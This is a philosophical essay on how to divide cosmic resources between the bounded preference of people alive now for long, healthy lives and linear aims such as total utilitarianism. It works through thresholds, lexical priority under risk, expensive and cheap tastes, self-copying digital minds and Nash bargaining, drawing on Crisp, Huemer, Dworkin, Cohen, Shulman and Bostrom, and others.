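Crisp's remedy is to give non-trivial benefits below a threshold absolute priority over any benefit above it. He places the threshold where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling special concern. Such an observer would see no reason to give fine wine to ten rich people rather than ten equally appreciative super-rich people merely because the rich are slightly worse off. Crisp thinks compassion for the badly off extends somewhat beyond their needs, so the threshold is higher than Braybrooke's list would suggest. Someone facing an early death is presumably below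 it. Nobody has priority above the threshold, and Crisp thinks utilitarianism is a plausible rule there, so a total utilitarian could have every star that the people below the threshold don't need.

This priority is very strict. With a threshold of 25, Crisp would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than raise any number of people from 26 to 100. A fixed welfare threshold also creates a problem with animals. If the threshold is 5, giving a contented dog better biscuits that raise it from 3 to 4 comes before giving 1,000 humans pain relief that raises them from 6 to 20. A cosmos full of simple, contented digital minds would create the same problem on a much larger scale, because their claims could come before ours for as long as they existed.

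In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes a milder version, in which the extra weight on helping the badly off shrinks smoothly to nothing as they approach the threshold. This removes the sudden jump, but numbers count everywhere, so enough chocolates can again outweigh eight billion lives.

### People who already exist

Urgency, need and sufficiency don't single out the eight billion people alive now. A child born on a distant planet in a million years will need health as much as anyone does today, and will have just as strong a claim to treatment if they fall ill. To put the present population first, we need a reason to favour people who already exist over people we might create.

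The philosopher Jan Narveson gave a well-known slogan in 1973, roughly that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Read strictly, the slogan expresses the person-affecting view, which puts the preference first without any multiplier.

The strict reading has a consequence for climate change that very few people can believe. Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future* that any action with a significant long-run effect changes which people are conceived. Suppose a government chooses cheap coal, and two centuries later people endure floods and famines but still have lives worth living. With cleaner energy, their ancestors would have met different partners or had children at different times, so these people would never have existed. The coal did not make them worse off, so on the strict reading the only harm that counts is harm to people who would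 have existed anyway. A defender might say that the policy wronged them without making them worse off, but then the view has to rest on something besides what is better for people.

Strict neutrality also implies that it isn't bad to create someone whose whole life is suffering. Many people therefore prefer an asymmetry, on which adding happy lives is neutral but adding miserable ones is bad. Mogensen raises a complication that the philosopher John Broome calls "greedy neutrality". If adding happy people makes an outcome neither better nor worse nor equally good, a change in their number may cancel out an improvement elsewhere. Almost any plan for the cosmos would change that number, so on this view even saving eight billion lives might not be an improvement overall. Mogensen doubts that this is a concern in his own examples, but thinks that if it is, it counts against the asymmetry.

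A more moderate view is that future people matter, but we may care more about people closer to us. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, compare this to a parent who looks after their own child first without thinking the child is worth more than other children. We have special obligations to people we live and work with, and these weaken over time. Later generations will probably be richer, which makes it unfair to demand large sacrifices from us for them. They may also never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern allows for this by discounting future welfare at 0.1 per cent a year, his assumed risk of extinction.

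At that rate, a life about 50,600 years from now counts 10²² times less than one today. Most reachable galaxies are many millions of light years away, so lives there would hardly count at all. But a civilisation spread over many stars would be much harder to wipe out, so a rate based on the risk of extinction shouldn't stay at 0.1 per cent for that long.

Special obligations are a better basis for extra weight, though they don't cover exactly the people alive now. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss Mogensen's proposal that each generation may care more about the next because they are its children. This kind of concern weakens gradually over the generations, so a baby born next year gets almost the same weight as one born yesterday. It also seems to have limits. Most people think a parent may refuse to sacrifice their child to save five strangers, but far fewer would say the same about five billion,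 and a reserved star could displace many more possible lives than that.

In his 2008 essay *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, Yudkowsky gave a different reason for favouring existing people. Physics suggests that the universe may be so large that every possible person exists somewhere. If space is infinite, for example, an exact copy of you should exist within about 10^(10^29) metres. If so, declining to create a person here doesn't deprive them of existence, and only makes it more likely that they live somewhere else. But we can change how well people live in our region. Killing citizens to replace them with happier babies would shorten the citizens' lives without giving the babies an existence they would otherwise lack.

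Yudkowsky admits that he is confused about this kind of reasoning, and commenters on the essay found gaps in it. One asked how anything we do could matter if every mind exists anyway and existing once is all that counts. Yudkowsky suggested that our actions might change how much of a mind exists, or what share of its futures go well. Another commenter, Carl, replied that a superintelligence concerned with those shares should run copies of rare and exotic minds, since it takes fewer copies to change their prospects, which would leave almost nothing for ordinary people. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes nobody's experience ever ends in death.

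The size of the universe can also count in favour of creating new people. Tarsney and Thomas found that, with a large enough background population, even average utilitarianism in practice assigns linearly increasing value to creating more people who are happier than the background average. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a weak basis for putting the living first, although it may ease some people's regret about the lives that a reserve displaces.

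### What the far future could demand of people now

The argument about priority also applies in the other direction. If possible people count as much as living ones, people in the far future may have first claim on what we own today, while long lives for everyone still take a lot of resources.

Mogensen argues that utilitarianism has this implication. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years, with at least a billion people at any time, some 10¹⁶ people will live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth as much as saving 100 million lives today. Philosophers usually illustrate how demanding utilitarianism is with the duty to give to the world's poor. Mogensen thinks that duties to improve the long-term future would override this duty, since it would be a striking coincidence if helping the poor were also the best way to improve that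 future.

Other theories have much the same implication. In one of Mogensen's examples, a trillion people will ever live. All of them have a welfare of 10, except for 1,000 sick people among the first 100 billion, who will have 0 unless we cure them. Curing them would add 10,000 units of welfare. A 1 per cent improvement for the 900 billion people still to come would add 90 billion, so an average utilitarian should prefer even a 1 in 8 million chance of that improvement to the cure.

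Under the asymmetry, the future still outweighs the present even if happy lives are left out entirely. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, 10¹⁶ future people would include about 31 billion cases, nearly four times the number of people now alive. Someone who rejects total utilitarianism to protect the present population may therefore still owe most of their resources to the future.

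Economists faced a version of this problem long before philosophers did. In 1928 Frank Ramsey calculated how much a society should save if it cares equally about every generation, and admitted that the answer was far more than anyone would normally recommend. Mogensen also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that utilitarians might have to favour transfers from today's poor to today's rich, who earn higher returns on their savings. The resulting growth could benefit so many later people that their gains outweigh the harm to today's poor.

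A common way to soften such demands is a "prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests extra weight. Mogensen argues that philosophers must rethink how large that extra weight would have to be when the far future is at stake. Someone who counts their own life as equal to 1,000 others is well protected against most requests from charities. But with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, they should still give up their life to reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than one part in ten trillion. This assumes that people today can predictably affect the far future, which is much less certain than the arithmetic. Still, the size of these demands explains why some people want a priority that holds however large the numbers are.

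### How a cheap preference takes everything

A priority that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh works well until there is some risk of failure. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes a donor who thinks one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of modest benefit to people whose lives are barely worth living. An art school could use the donor's money to look for talent, and almost anybody has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training. Art can therefore absorb all the world's charitable funds, leaving nothing for the people whose lives are barely worth living.

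The same happens to a cheap preference with lexical priority. Suppose that with *x* stars set aside, the chance that the eight billion fail to get their long lives is 0.01/*x*. One star leaves a risk of 1 per cent, ten stars leave 0.1 per cent, and every star after that still helps slightly. Increasing the reserve from 10²¹ stars to all 10²² cuts the risk from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²⁴. On average, this saves less than a ten-trillionth of one life, but it gives up room for 9 × 10³¹ people, even at Bostrom's cautious figure of ten billion per star. Someone who gives the eight billion lexical priority has to accept this exchange.

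If the preference has lexical priority, its holder won't settle for satisfying it almost completely. It will keep adding resources to become more certain, like the AI with a modest goal that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. More resources may eventually stop reducing the real risks, since extra defences can fail or cause accidents. But the holder will still use the last star for the preference if there is any chance that doing so would help on balance.

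The Center for Reducing Suffering replies to Huemer that giving lexical priority to preventing extreme suffering need not confine us to a narrow range of actions. This reply has some force here, because a large and happy civilisation might protect the eight billion better than 10²² stars full of guards and spare hospitals would. The linear aim would then be served quite well, but only as a means of protection. Any star that could make the eight billion slightly safer in some other way would be used that way instead.

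### Thresholds, caps and finite weight

One response is to ignore small risks. Huemer considers applying the priority only when an action is certain to violate it, but almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never apply. A risk threshold is more promising. For example, we might forbid any project that adds more than a one in a million chance of disaster for the eight billion, and weigh the benefits of less risky projects in the ordinary way.

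Huemer objects that permitted actions can combine into a forbidden one. A million independent projects, each just under the limit, would together bring a 63 per cent chance of disaster. Huemer thinks that applying the limit to the whole series instead would fail in courts of law. Even with a very cautious standard of proof, courts will convict some innocent people over millions of trials, so an absolute ban on a high total risk of convicting the innocent would rule out almost any justice system. If each juror instead had to count only the risks they had personally taken, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

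These problems are less serious for one authority that divides up the cosmos in a single plan. It could require a total risk below one in a billion, which takes ten million stars in the example above, and give the remaining resources to the linear aim. The problems return if many independent groups or generations make the decisions, because each has to know how much of the permitted risk the others have used. And if some danger keeps the total risk above one in a billion whatever anyone does, the requirement is never met, and everything again goes to the preference.

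A separate risk limit for each person has a different flaw. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by destroying one randomly chosen city out of ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If nobody may face more than a 10 per cent risk of having their rights violated, he has to destroy a city. Similarly, if each living person may face a one in a million risk, a lottery that is certain to kill 8,000 of the eight billion is allowed.

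A cap limits the resources rather than the risk by giving the present population first claim on one star, or on the Milky Way, and no claim on anything else. This guarantees that the preference uses only a small share of cosmic resources, but a cap that is too low causes avoidable deaths. In the example, a second star would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent and save 40 million people on average, but a one-star cap rules it out. A cap the size of the Milky Way leaves a risk of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the exact size of such a large cap hardly matters to the people it protects.

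Huemer suggests dropping lexical priority and giving the higher reason a large but finite weight *W*, so that a chance *p* of violating it counts for *p* × *W*. If eight billion long lives are worth as much as the happiness from *k* stars, the best reserve of *x* stars in the example minimises 0.01*k*/*x* + *x*, the expected loss from failure plus the stars given up. That reserve is √(0.01*k*) stars, so a weight a hundred times larger increases it only tenfold.

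| Rule | Stars set aside | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | 10²² (all) | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Total risk of at most one in a billion | 10⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Cap of one star | 1 | 10⁻² |
| Cap of the Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Finite weight, *k* = 10⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Finite weight, *k* = 10²² | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² |

Someone who sets *k* at 10²² values the eight billion lives as highly as everything else the reachable universe could hold. No achievable amount of happiness would then justify letting all those people die for certain, which is most of what people want from lexical priority. Yet the reserve uses only a trillionth of the stars. It would use all of them only if *k* were 10⁴⁶, which would value the eight billion lives as highly as 10²⁴ universes like ours.

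Knight recommends a similar change to theories of having enough, so that reaching the threshold counts heavily but not absolutely, and concedes that the weights would then be hard to specify. In the cosmic case they are also hard to defend. If each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds with lives as good as ours, a *k* of 10²² makes every living person count as much as about 10³⁷ possible people, which special obligations can hardly justify. With a much smaller *k*, the reserve still protects the present population well, but anyone who holds the preference has to admit that some achievable number of happy lives would be worth more than all of ours.

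## Whether being easy to satisfy gives a preference a claim

When a preference is easy to satisfy, people can more easily act on a reason to satisfy it, but the ease doesn't give them a reason. It can sway someone who already gives the preference a little weight, but not someone who gives it none.

Low cost matters when choosing which claims to meet on a limited budget. A hospital with $1 million might be able to treat either one patient for the whole sum or 1,000 equally ill patients for $1,000 each. It should treat the thousand, because more people recover. But none of the thousand has a stronger claim than the patient whose treatment costs $1 million.

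So if the wish for a long and healthy life has a claim on resources, the claim has to come from something other than how easy the wish is to satisfy. Fairness is one possible source. Political philosophers have studied how fairness relates to the resources a preference requires by asking what a society owes to people with expensive tastes.

### Champagne and hamburgers

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One child is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave the playboy more than the poet, because pleasing the playboy costs more. Most people would accept a larger share for the blind child but not for the playboy. Dworkin concludes that equality should apply to people's resources instead of their welfare.

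Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, gives a similar case. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a £10 steak, and Harry gets 10 units from a £2 hamburger. With £10 each, Steve has 10 units and Harry has 50. To make their welfare equal, we would have to give Steve £16.67 of the £20 and Harry £3.33, which brings both to 16.67 units if they can buy fractions of a meal. Harry loses two thirds of his money and two thirds of his welfare because he is easy to please.

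Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that other people shouldn't have to pay for tastes like the playboy's, but only when those who have the tastes are responsible for them. In Dworkin's example, Louis trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. He has no claim to extra money because he chose to do this. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and hates fishing, which he can. He couldn't help developing either attitude, so Cohen thinks a society committed to equality should subsidise his photography.

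Knight reports that Cohen's later view, from 2004, also favours compensation for many tastes that people chose, provided they judged the object of the taste to be valuable. Cohen's reason is that asking someone to give up such a taste would alienate them from something deep in them. Knight objects that people hardly ever cultivate a taste without some judgement of value, so Cohen's view comes close to plain equality of welfare.

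This matters for cosmic resources because a linear aim is the most expensive taste possible, and people usually hold it because of a judgement about value. If society had to compensate them for every shortfall, it would owe them every star. We can avoid this by using Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which concern one's own life, and preferences about other people's shares or the world in general. He argues that only personal preferences should count when we compare people's welfare. On this view, a total utilitarian's plans for distant galaxies give them no claim to extra resources. My wish that you live a long life gives me no claim either, but your own wish to live does count, and eight billion such wishes make up the bounded preference.

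Suppose one group holds that bounded preference, another holds a linear aim, and they divide all reachable resources. An equal division would give the first group ten billion galaxies, almost all of them useless to it. To satisfy both groups to the same degree, we would give the first group a share of *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the share that fully satisfies it. If *c* is one galaxy in 20 billion, both groups get all but about one part in 20 billion of what they want. Similar treatment was very unfair to Harry because he had a use for every pound he lost, whereas the first group gives up galaxies that would not have made its members' lives any longer or healthier. They also give up the chance to want more later, which is a serious loss if their present wants are a poor guide to what is good for them.

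### Content with little

Contentment is often a poor guide to how resources should be distributed. Dworkin describes Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar success at work and about the same daily enjoyment. Jack rates his life highly because he thinks any busy, ordinary life is full of value, while Jill rates hers low because she thinks such lives are worth very little. It would be strange to take money from Jack and give it to Jill for that reason, because their lives are much the same and they differ mainly in their beliefs about life.

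Dworkin suggests comparing what people can reasonably regret. A person can reasonably regret missing the normal span of life, but not failing to live as long as Methuselah. They can also reasonably regret having less than their fair share of resources, so we need a view about fair shares before we can say which regrets are reasonable. The size of a fair share therefore can't depend simply on how much people complain. Eighty years may also stop being enough by Dworkin's standard, since someone who died at eighty would have a great deal to regret if medicine made a thousand healthy years normal.

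Cohen also uses disability to argue that satisfaction is not all that matters. Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens, is happier than most people and needs very little to stay that way. Cohen thinks Tim should get a wheelchair anyway, because being unable to walk is a disadvantage whether or not it makes him sad. Similarly, people can have a claim to medical care even if they have learned to bear their illness cheerfully.

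Cohen still gives contentment some weight. Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, starts with very modest desires, then reads Hemingway and wants to see bullfights in Spain. He still needs less money than most people to be equally happy. Cohen would let him have the fare, but also thinks it reasonable for Jude to accept somewhat less than the normal income. In his view, a person who needs less money to be happy can fairly receive less, as long as the difference is not too large.

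In the worst cases, deprivation produces the contentment. Philosophers call preferences that people form by adjusting to what is available "adaptive preferences", and those of women in sexist societies are a standard example. Prospect's review of Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that men generally learn to expect more from life than women, so it takes more resources to satisfy them to the same degree. Equalizing satisfaction would then give women fewer resources because they had learned to expect less.

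The wish for a healthy life is unlikely to be an adaptive preference, meaning one produced by hardship, since hardship tends to shrink it. Someone who has watched most of their relatives die at sixty may say that sixty years is plenty. If we ask such people how much they want, we may set the reserve too low. It would be safer to ask what they would want if they had seen the alternatives.

### Teaching the next generation to want less

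People can also deliberately make others content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the living have a permanent, one-sided power over future people and can influence what those people will desire. In *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, Zwarthoed (2015) asks whether a generation could use this power to excuse its own consumption. Suppose justice requires each generation to leave the next with prospects for satisfying its preferences at least as good as those it inherited. Parents could then teach their children to want little, use up most of the resources themselves, and claim to have left them just as well off.

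Zwarthoed does not object to teaching frugality. Cheap preferences can be good to have, such as a taste for watching sunsets. Parents can't avoid shaping their children's tastes, because any upbringing accustoms a child to some kind of food, clothes and toys. If parents don't try to guide those tastes, advertisers will. Parents may also have to live frugally to set an example, which would leave more for their children. But this is a weak safeguard, because people who aren't raising or teaching children could go on consuming as before.

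The method of teaching matters more. Conditioning would fix easily satisfied preferences so firmly that the children never questioned them. A liberal education would instil the same habits but also give the children the skills to examine and reject them later. If only satisfaction matters, conditioning seems better, because conditioned children are less likely to want what they can't have. Educators might even condition them to endorse their own frugality.

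Zwarthoed replies that satisfaction itself gives us a reason to prefer the liberal method. People's bodies and temperaments differ in ways that educators can't foresee. If children learn to feel ashamed of eating meat, and some of them later lose the ability to use plant protein efficiently, those children will do badly unless they can change their minds. Educators will also make mistakes about religion or sex, and children who can't question what they learned about consumption probably won't be able to question what they learned about those subjects either.

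But the freedom to revise a preference means little if the resources for any other way of life are gone. The older generation must therefore leave more than its children's cheap preferences require. Zwarthoed doesn't think it must leave as much as possible, because many of the children will remain frugal and because a meaningful choice depends more on variety than on quantity. Following Raz, she notes that a city apartment and a country cottage offer more of a choice than many similar houses. So parents who teach frugality may consume somewhat more than they otherwise could, but they may not use up everything their children could do without.

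A generation preparing to settle other galaxies could similarly raise children who want only eighty years on a sunny planet. By Zwarthoed's reasoning, it should leave them room to want more, and this would take a tiny share of the resources in space. The Sun's whole output is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but reserving all of it would use only 10⁻²² of the reachable stars. No reserve would be large enough to satisfy a grandchild who became a total utilitarian.

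The argument for autonomy is harder to apply to minds that people design. Shulman and Bostrom consider building digital minds that reliably support the rights and privileges of existing humans. They take seriously the worry that controlling a child's inclinations in detail is wrong in itself, but see two differences. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default. And a person with engineered desires may have deeper inclinations that conflict with them, whereas a programmer might build a mind without this conflict.

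If programmers could fit a digital mind's temperament to its easily satisfied preferences, those preferences would not frustrate a hidden temperament, and half of Zwarthoed's case against conditioning would no longer apply. The other half would remain, because programmers can be wrong about what else they instil. They would also have a motive to get this wrong, since a mind that wants little leaves more resources for them.

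### Fourteen stars and a red button

Some engineered preferences would take almost no resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. The first already has what it wants, and one press would satisfy every mind that wanted that button pressed, whether there were ten or 10²⁵ of them.

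If welfare is getting what one wants, these minds are as well off as anyone could be. On Bostrom's figures, one star could run 10²⁵ minds as complex as a human brain, and all of them could be completely satisfied. Each mind's preference is bounded and takes almost no resources to satisfy, but the aim of creating as many such minds as possible is linear in resources. If the minds care only about fourteen stars, we could, absurdly, switch each one off a second after creating it and its preference would still be satisfied, because the stars would still be there.

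Pressing the button for an existing mind that badly wants it pressed seems kind. Creating a mind in order to press the button for it is more like taking out a loan in order to repay it. Someone with a person-affecting view can say that the second act improves nothing, since nobody would have missed out if the mind had never existed. A total utilitarian who equates welfare with satisfied preferences has to count it as an improvement.

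Giving simple minds less weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weight falls fast enough. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, is willing to give a tiny weight even to a thermostat's "preference" for a room at 22.5 degrees, though he would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. Suppose a thermostat counts for a trillionth of a person. Simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second by Bostrom's estimate, so thermostats would be the better use of computing power if each needed fewer than 100,000 operations a second. Checking a temperature once a second should take far fewer. To avoid filling the universe with thermostats, we have to say that weight falls at least as fast as the computing power a system needs, or that the preferences of systems below some level of complexity don't count at all.

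The methods that give every view "equal say" make this worse if we use them to compare individuals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these methods can give a thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, because they depend only on the structure of preferences. They also leave out the emotions by which we ordinarily judge how strongly someone wants something.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss several filters that philosophers have used to decide which preferences contribute to a person's welfare. One requires preferences to be reasonable, which excludes a man's obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Another requires the person to endorse the preference, perhaps by wanting to have it. A third requires psychological depth, such as a tendency to feel joy when things go well and stress when they don't.

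| Preference | Reasonable | Endorsed | Psychologically deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long and healthy life | Yes | By most people | Yes |
| A red button pressed, in a very simple program | Doubtful | No | No |
| A red button pressed, in a mind built to care about it | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Friendship in virtual reality, in a mind built to want it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wish for a healthy life does well on all three. People want health for the sake of nearly everything else they want, and illness brings pain and fear. Endorsement is the least secure, because some people wish they didn't want to live so long, and babies can't endorse anything. But a baby's pain matters, so endorsement can't be a strict requirement. Cohen similarly argues that some adults with harmful cravings are too unreflective to wish the cravings away but deserve help as much as anyone.

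The filters exclude the simplest button-lovers, but not minds designed to pass them. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could meet the requirements of endorsement and depth, and could have versions of love, knowledge and achievement in virtual reality using few resources. Such minds would pass every filter that we do. None of the filters measures the resources needed to satisfy a preference, so we can't use them to decide what to do when too many preferences pass.

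### Too many small claims

If each claim uses a fraction *c* of all resources, 1/*c* claimants use up everything. At one galaxy each, the limit is 20 billion claimants, and today's eight billion people would take 40 per cent of the reachable universe. At one star each, the limit is 10²² claimants. If a digital mind and all its copies each made one copy a day, they would pass that limit in 74 days. A single star could run all those copies, but no ship could have reached even the nearest other star by then.

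The same thing can happen to a public budget on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds that copy themselves quickly had an equal right to it, each payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Suppose the budget is all the sunlight that falls on Earth, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, divided equally. If one digital mind and its copies double in number every day, each share will fall below the 100 watts that a human body needs within 51 days. Rationing by benefit would be no better for humans, because the energy that gives a human another day might give a digital mind another year.

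These claimants need not have silly preferences. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. A mature mind that could live for centuries but faces deletion next week may want a long life as much as we do, and for much the same reasons. But a policy of meeting every easily satisfied preference would be easy to exploit. Someone who wanted the whole universe turned into hedonium could create 10²² minds, each of which wanted only one particular star turned into hedonium.

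One response is to limit the creation of claimants. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by setting a quota or by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If we would accept such rules for humans who could reproduce this quickly, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds that can.

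The bond also fits Cohen's emphasis on responsibility. A new mind didn't choose its preferences, but its creator chose to make it, so the resources it needs should come out of the creator's share. Someone with a linear aim could then fill their own star systems with contented minds without taking anything from anyone else. It is harder to decide what to do when the creator broke the rules and has no resources left. Refusing to support the mind punishes it for what its creator did, while supporting it from common resources encourages others to break the rules too.

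We could instead give priority to claimants who already exist. A modest extra weight would not protect them for long. If each counted for a thousand newcomers, ten more doublings of the new population would cancel the advantage. Strict priority would protect them only if it had a fixed cutoff date, because "existing people first" includes every new mind as soon as it exists. But a fixed date treats a child born the next day worse for no reason the child could accept. Shulman and Bostrom also endorse a principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. A reserve for people alive on a certain date is compatible with that principle only if it is justified by something other than status, such as a promise made to them.

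A fixed total budget protects the linear aim best. If all bounded preferences together get one star, the loss is 10⁻²² of the total, however many claimants appear. But each new claimant still reduces the others' shares. If the budget were the Sun's whole output and the number of claimants doubled daily, equal shares would fall below 100 watts each after 82 days. That is only 31 days longer than a budget of the sunlight reaching Earth would last, though the Sun's output is two billion times larger.

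The fixed budget and the bond work better together. The budget limits how much the linear aim can lose, and the bond stops newcomers from diluting the shares of people who depend on the budget. Ordinary children could share in the budget without a bond, because human families grow slowly enough for a civilisation to plan for them. Digital parents could fairly ask for the same exemption if they agreed to reproduce no faster than humans do.

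## Bargains between holders of bounded and linear aims

People who want very different things from the universe can divide the stars by bargaining if each side has something the other wants. They don't have to agree on how many stars a human life is worth.

### Trading on a moral disagreement

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that people can make only because their moral views differ. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the benefit to the world far outweighs their own small sacrifice. Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000, she to a gun-rights charity and he to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would roughly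 cancel out, so they agree to send the money to Oxfam, which they both support.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, applies the idea to space. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Each group would then get almost the best future it can imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade might produce this outcome even if one group were a tiny minority.

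Two people with linear aims usually gain much less from bargaining with each other, because every galaxy that goes to one is lost to the other. They can avoid the conflict only with a "hybrid good" that serves both aims, such as a society whose members are both very blissful, for the hedonists, and very wise, for those who prize wisdom. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that if two people own a galaxy each, and a hybrid achieves 99.999 per cent of what both want in both galaxies, each has only doubled what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems. People with similar views can be the worst trading partners. For example, two people who want the cosmos to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

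A linear group with a bounded partner can hope for much more. If it starts with a millionth of the galaxies and ends with nearly all of them, its share grows almost a millionfold. But it has to offer something its partner still lacks, which can't be galaxies if the partner is a majority that securely owns the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that could support a trade, such as how much each group cares about where its resources are, how soon it gets them, or how risky they are. They mostly imagine people bargaining before settlement, over claims to places nobody has reached. A total utilitarian could then fund medical research now in return for title to distant galaxies.

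### Nash's formula

Many divisions of the universe would be better for both sides than a fight, so we need a way to say which one they would choose. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) sets out four conditions that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Rescaling either side's values should not change the deal. No other possible deal should be better for one side without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. Removing an option that they would not have chosen anyway should not change the deal. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. For example, gains of 4 and 4, with a product of 16, beat gains of 2 and 6, with a product of 12.

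Let *x* be the fraction of reachable resources that goes to the bounded party, and suppose that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The linear party's gain is 1 − *x*. If the bounded party has the step function, its gain is *x*/*c* until *x* reaches *c*, and the product of the two gains is (*x*/*c*)(1 − *x*). This product rises until *x* reaches *c*, as long as *c* is less than half of the reachable resources. Beyond *c* the product is 1 − *x*, which falls, so the bounded party gets exactly *c*.

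With the smooth function, the product is

*x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *c*)

Setting its derivative to zero gives *x*² + 2*cx* − *c* = 0, so *x* = √(*c* + *c*²) − *c*, which is approximately √*c* when *c* is small. If *c* is 10⁻¹⁰, or two galaxies out of 20 billion, the bounded party gets a share of 10⁻⁵, or 200,000 galaxies. The bounded party is then 99.999 per cent satisfied, and the linear party gives up 0.001 per cent of the galaxies.

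The share is so much larger than *c* because the formula compares proportional changes. Going from two galaxies to twenty raises the bounded party's satisfaction from 50 to 91 per cent, while the linear party loses less than a billionth of what it has. The bounded party's share grows until one more galaxy would raise its satisfaction by the same percentage as it would lower the linear party's.

Someone who gave both aims equal weight on scales from 0 to 1 would choose almost the same division. But the bargainers don't need a common scale. Multiplying either side's values by ten, or by 10²², multiplies every product by the same number and doesn't change which deal is best, so neither side can get more by claiming that its stakes are enormous.

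A party with bounded aims can get more by seeming harder to please. In this example, a party fully content with two galaxies gets two, while one only half content with two gets 200,000. A party with the step function therefore has a reason to pretend to have the smooth one, if only to have spare galaxies in case its wants change. Being fooled would matter little to the linear party, which would lose a thousandth of 1 per cent of its galaxies.

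### Unequal power and other fallbacks

To allow for unequal power, we can raise each side's gain to an exponent equal to its share of the bargaining power before multiplying. If the bounded party has power *p*, the step function gives it *c* whenever *p* is at least *c*, and a share of *p* otherwise. With the smooth function it gets about √(*pc*/(1 − *p*)), until its power becomes extremely small. With *c* still at two galaxies, the results are:

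| Bounded party's power | Galaxies with the step function | Galaxies with the smooth function | Satisfaction with the smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 2 million | 99.9999% |
| 50% | 2 | 200,000 | 99.999% |
| 1% | 2 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 2 | 200 | 99% |
| One in ten billion | 2 | 1.2 | 38% |

A bounded party can therefore lose nearly all its power and still get nearly everything it wants. The linear party, by contrast, would keep only 1 − *p* of the universe in a bargain with another linear party with power *p*.

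What each side would get without a deal matters more. Suppose the linear party could win a war and take everything, losing only a few galaxies in the fighting. The two sides would then have only those few galaxies to bargain over. A bounded party with the step function still gets its two galaxies if the linear party would lose at least four in the war. If the linear party would lose two, the bounded party gets one. If it would lose none, the bounded party gets nothing, even though it wants so little. If instead each side were equally likely to win the war and the winner took everything, the bounded party would again get about 200,000 galaxies under the smooth function, because both sides would have half of what they want at stake.

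Secure property can prevent a deal that both sides would gladly make to avoid a war. If each side already owns half the galaxies and neither can attack, any transfer of galaxies makes one side worse off or, with the step function, leaves the giver no better off. The bounded party may then keep ten billion galaxies it has almost no use for, unless the linear party can offer something other than galaxies.

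### Bargaining with oneself

An undecided person can bargain too, by imagining representatives for each moral view they find plausible. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops Bostrom's idea of a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, which might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which the delegates don't know, so that the person avoids acting on a view that hardly any delegate supports.

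In their dinner example, Kira has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, a view that favours pork pie. She divides the other 60 per cent among three views that forbid the pie, one of which, with 10 per cent, also forbids the linguine with clams. Few delegates rank lentil curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so it probably wins.

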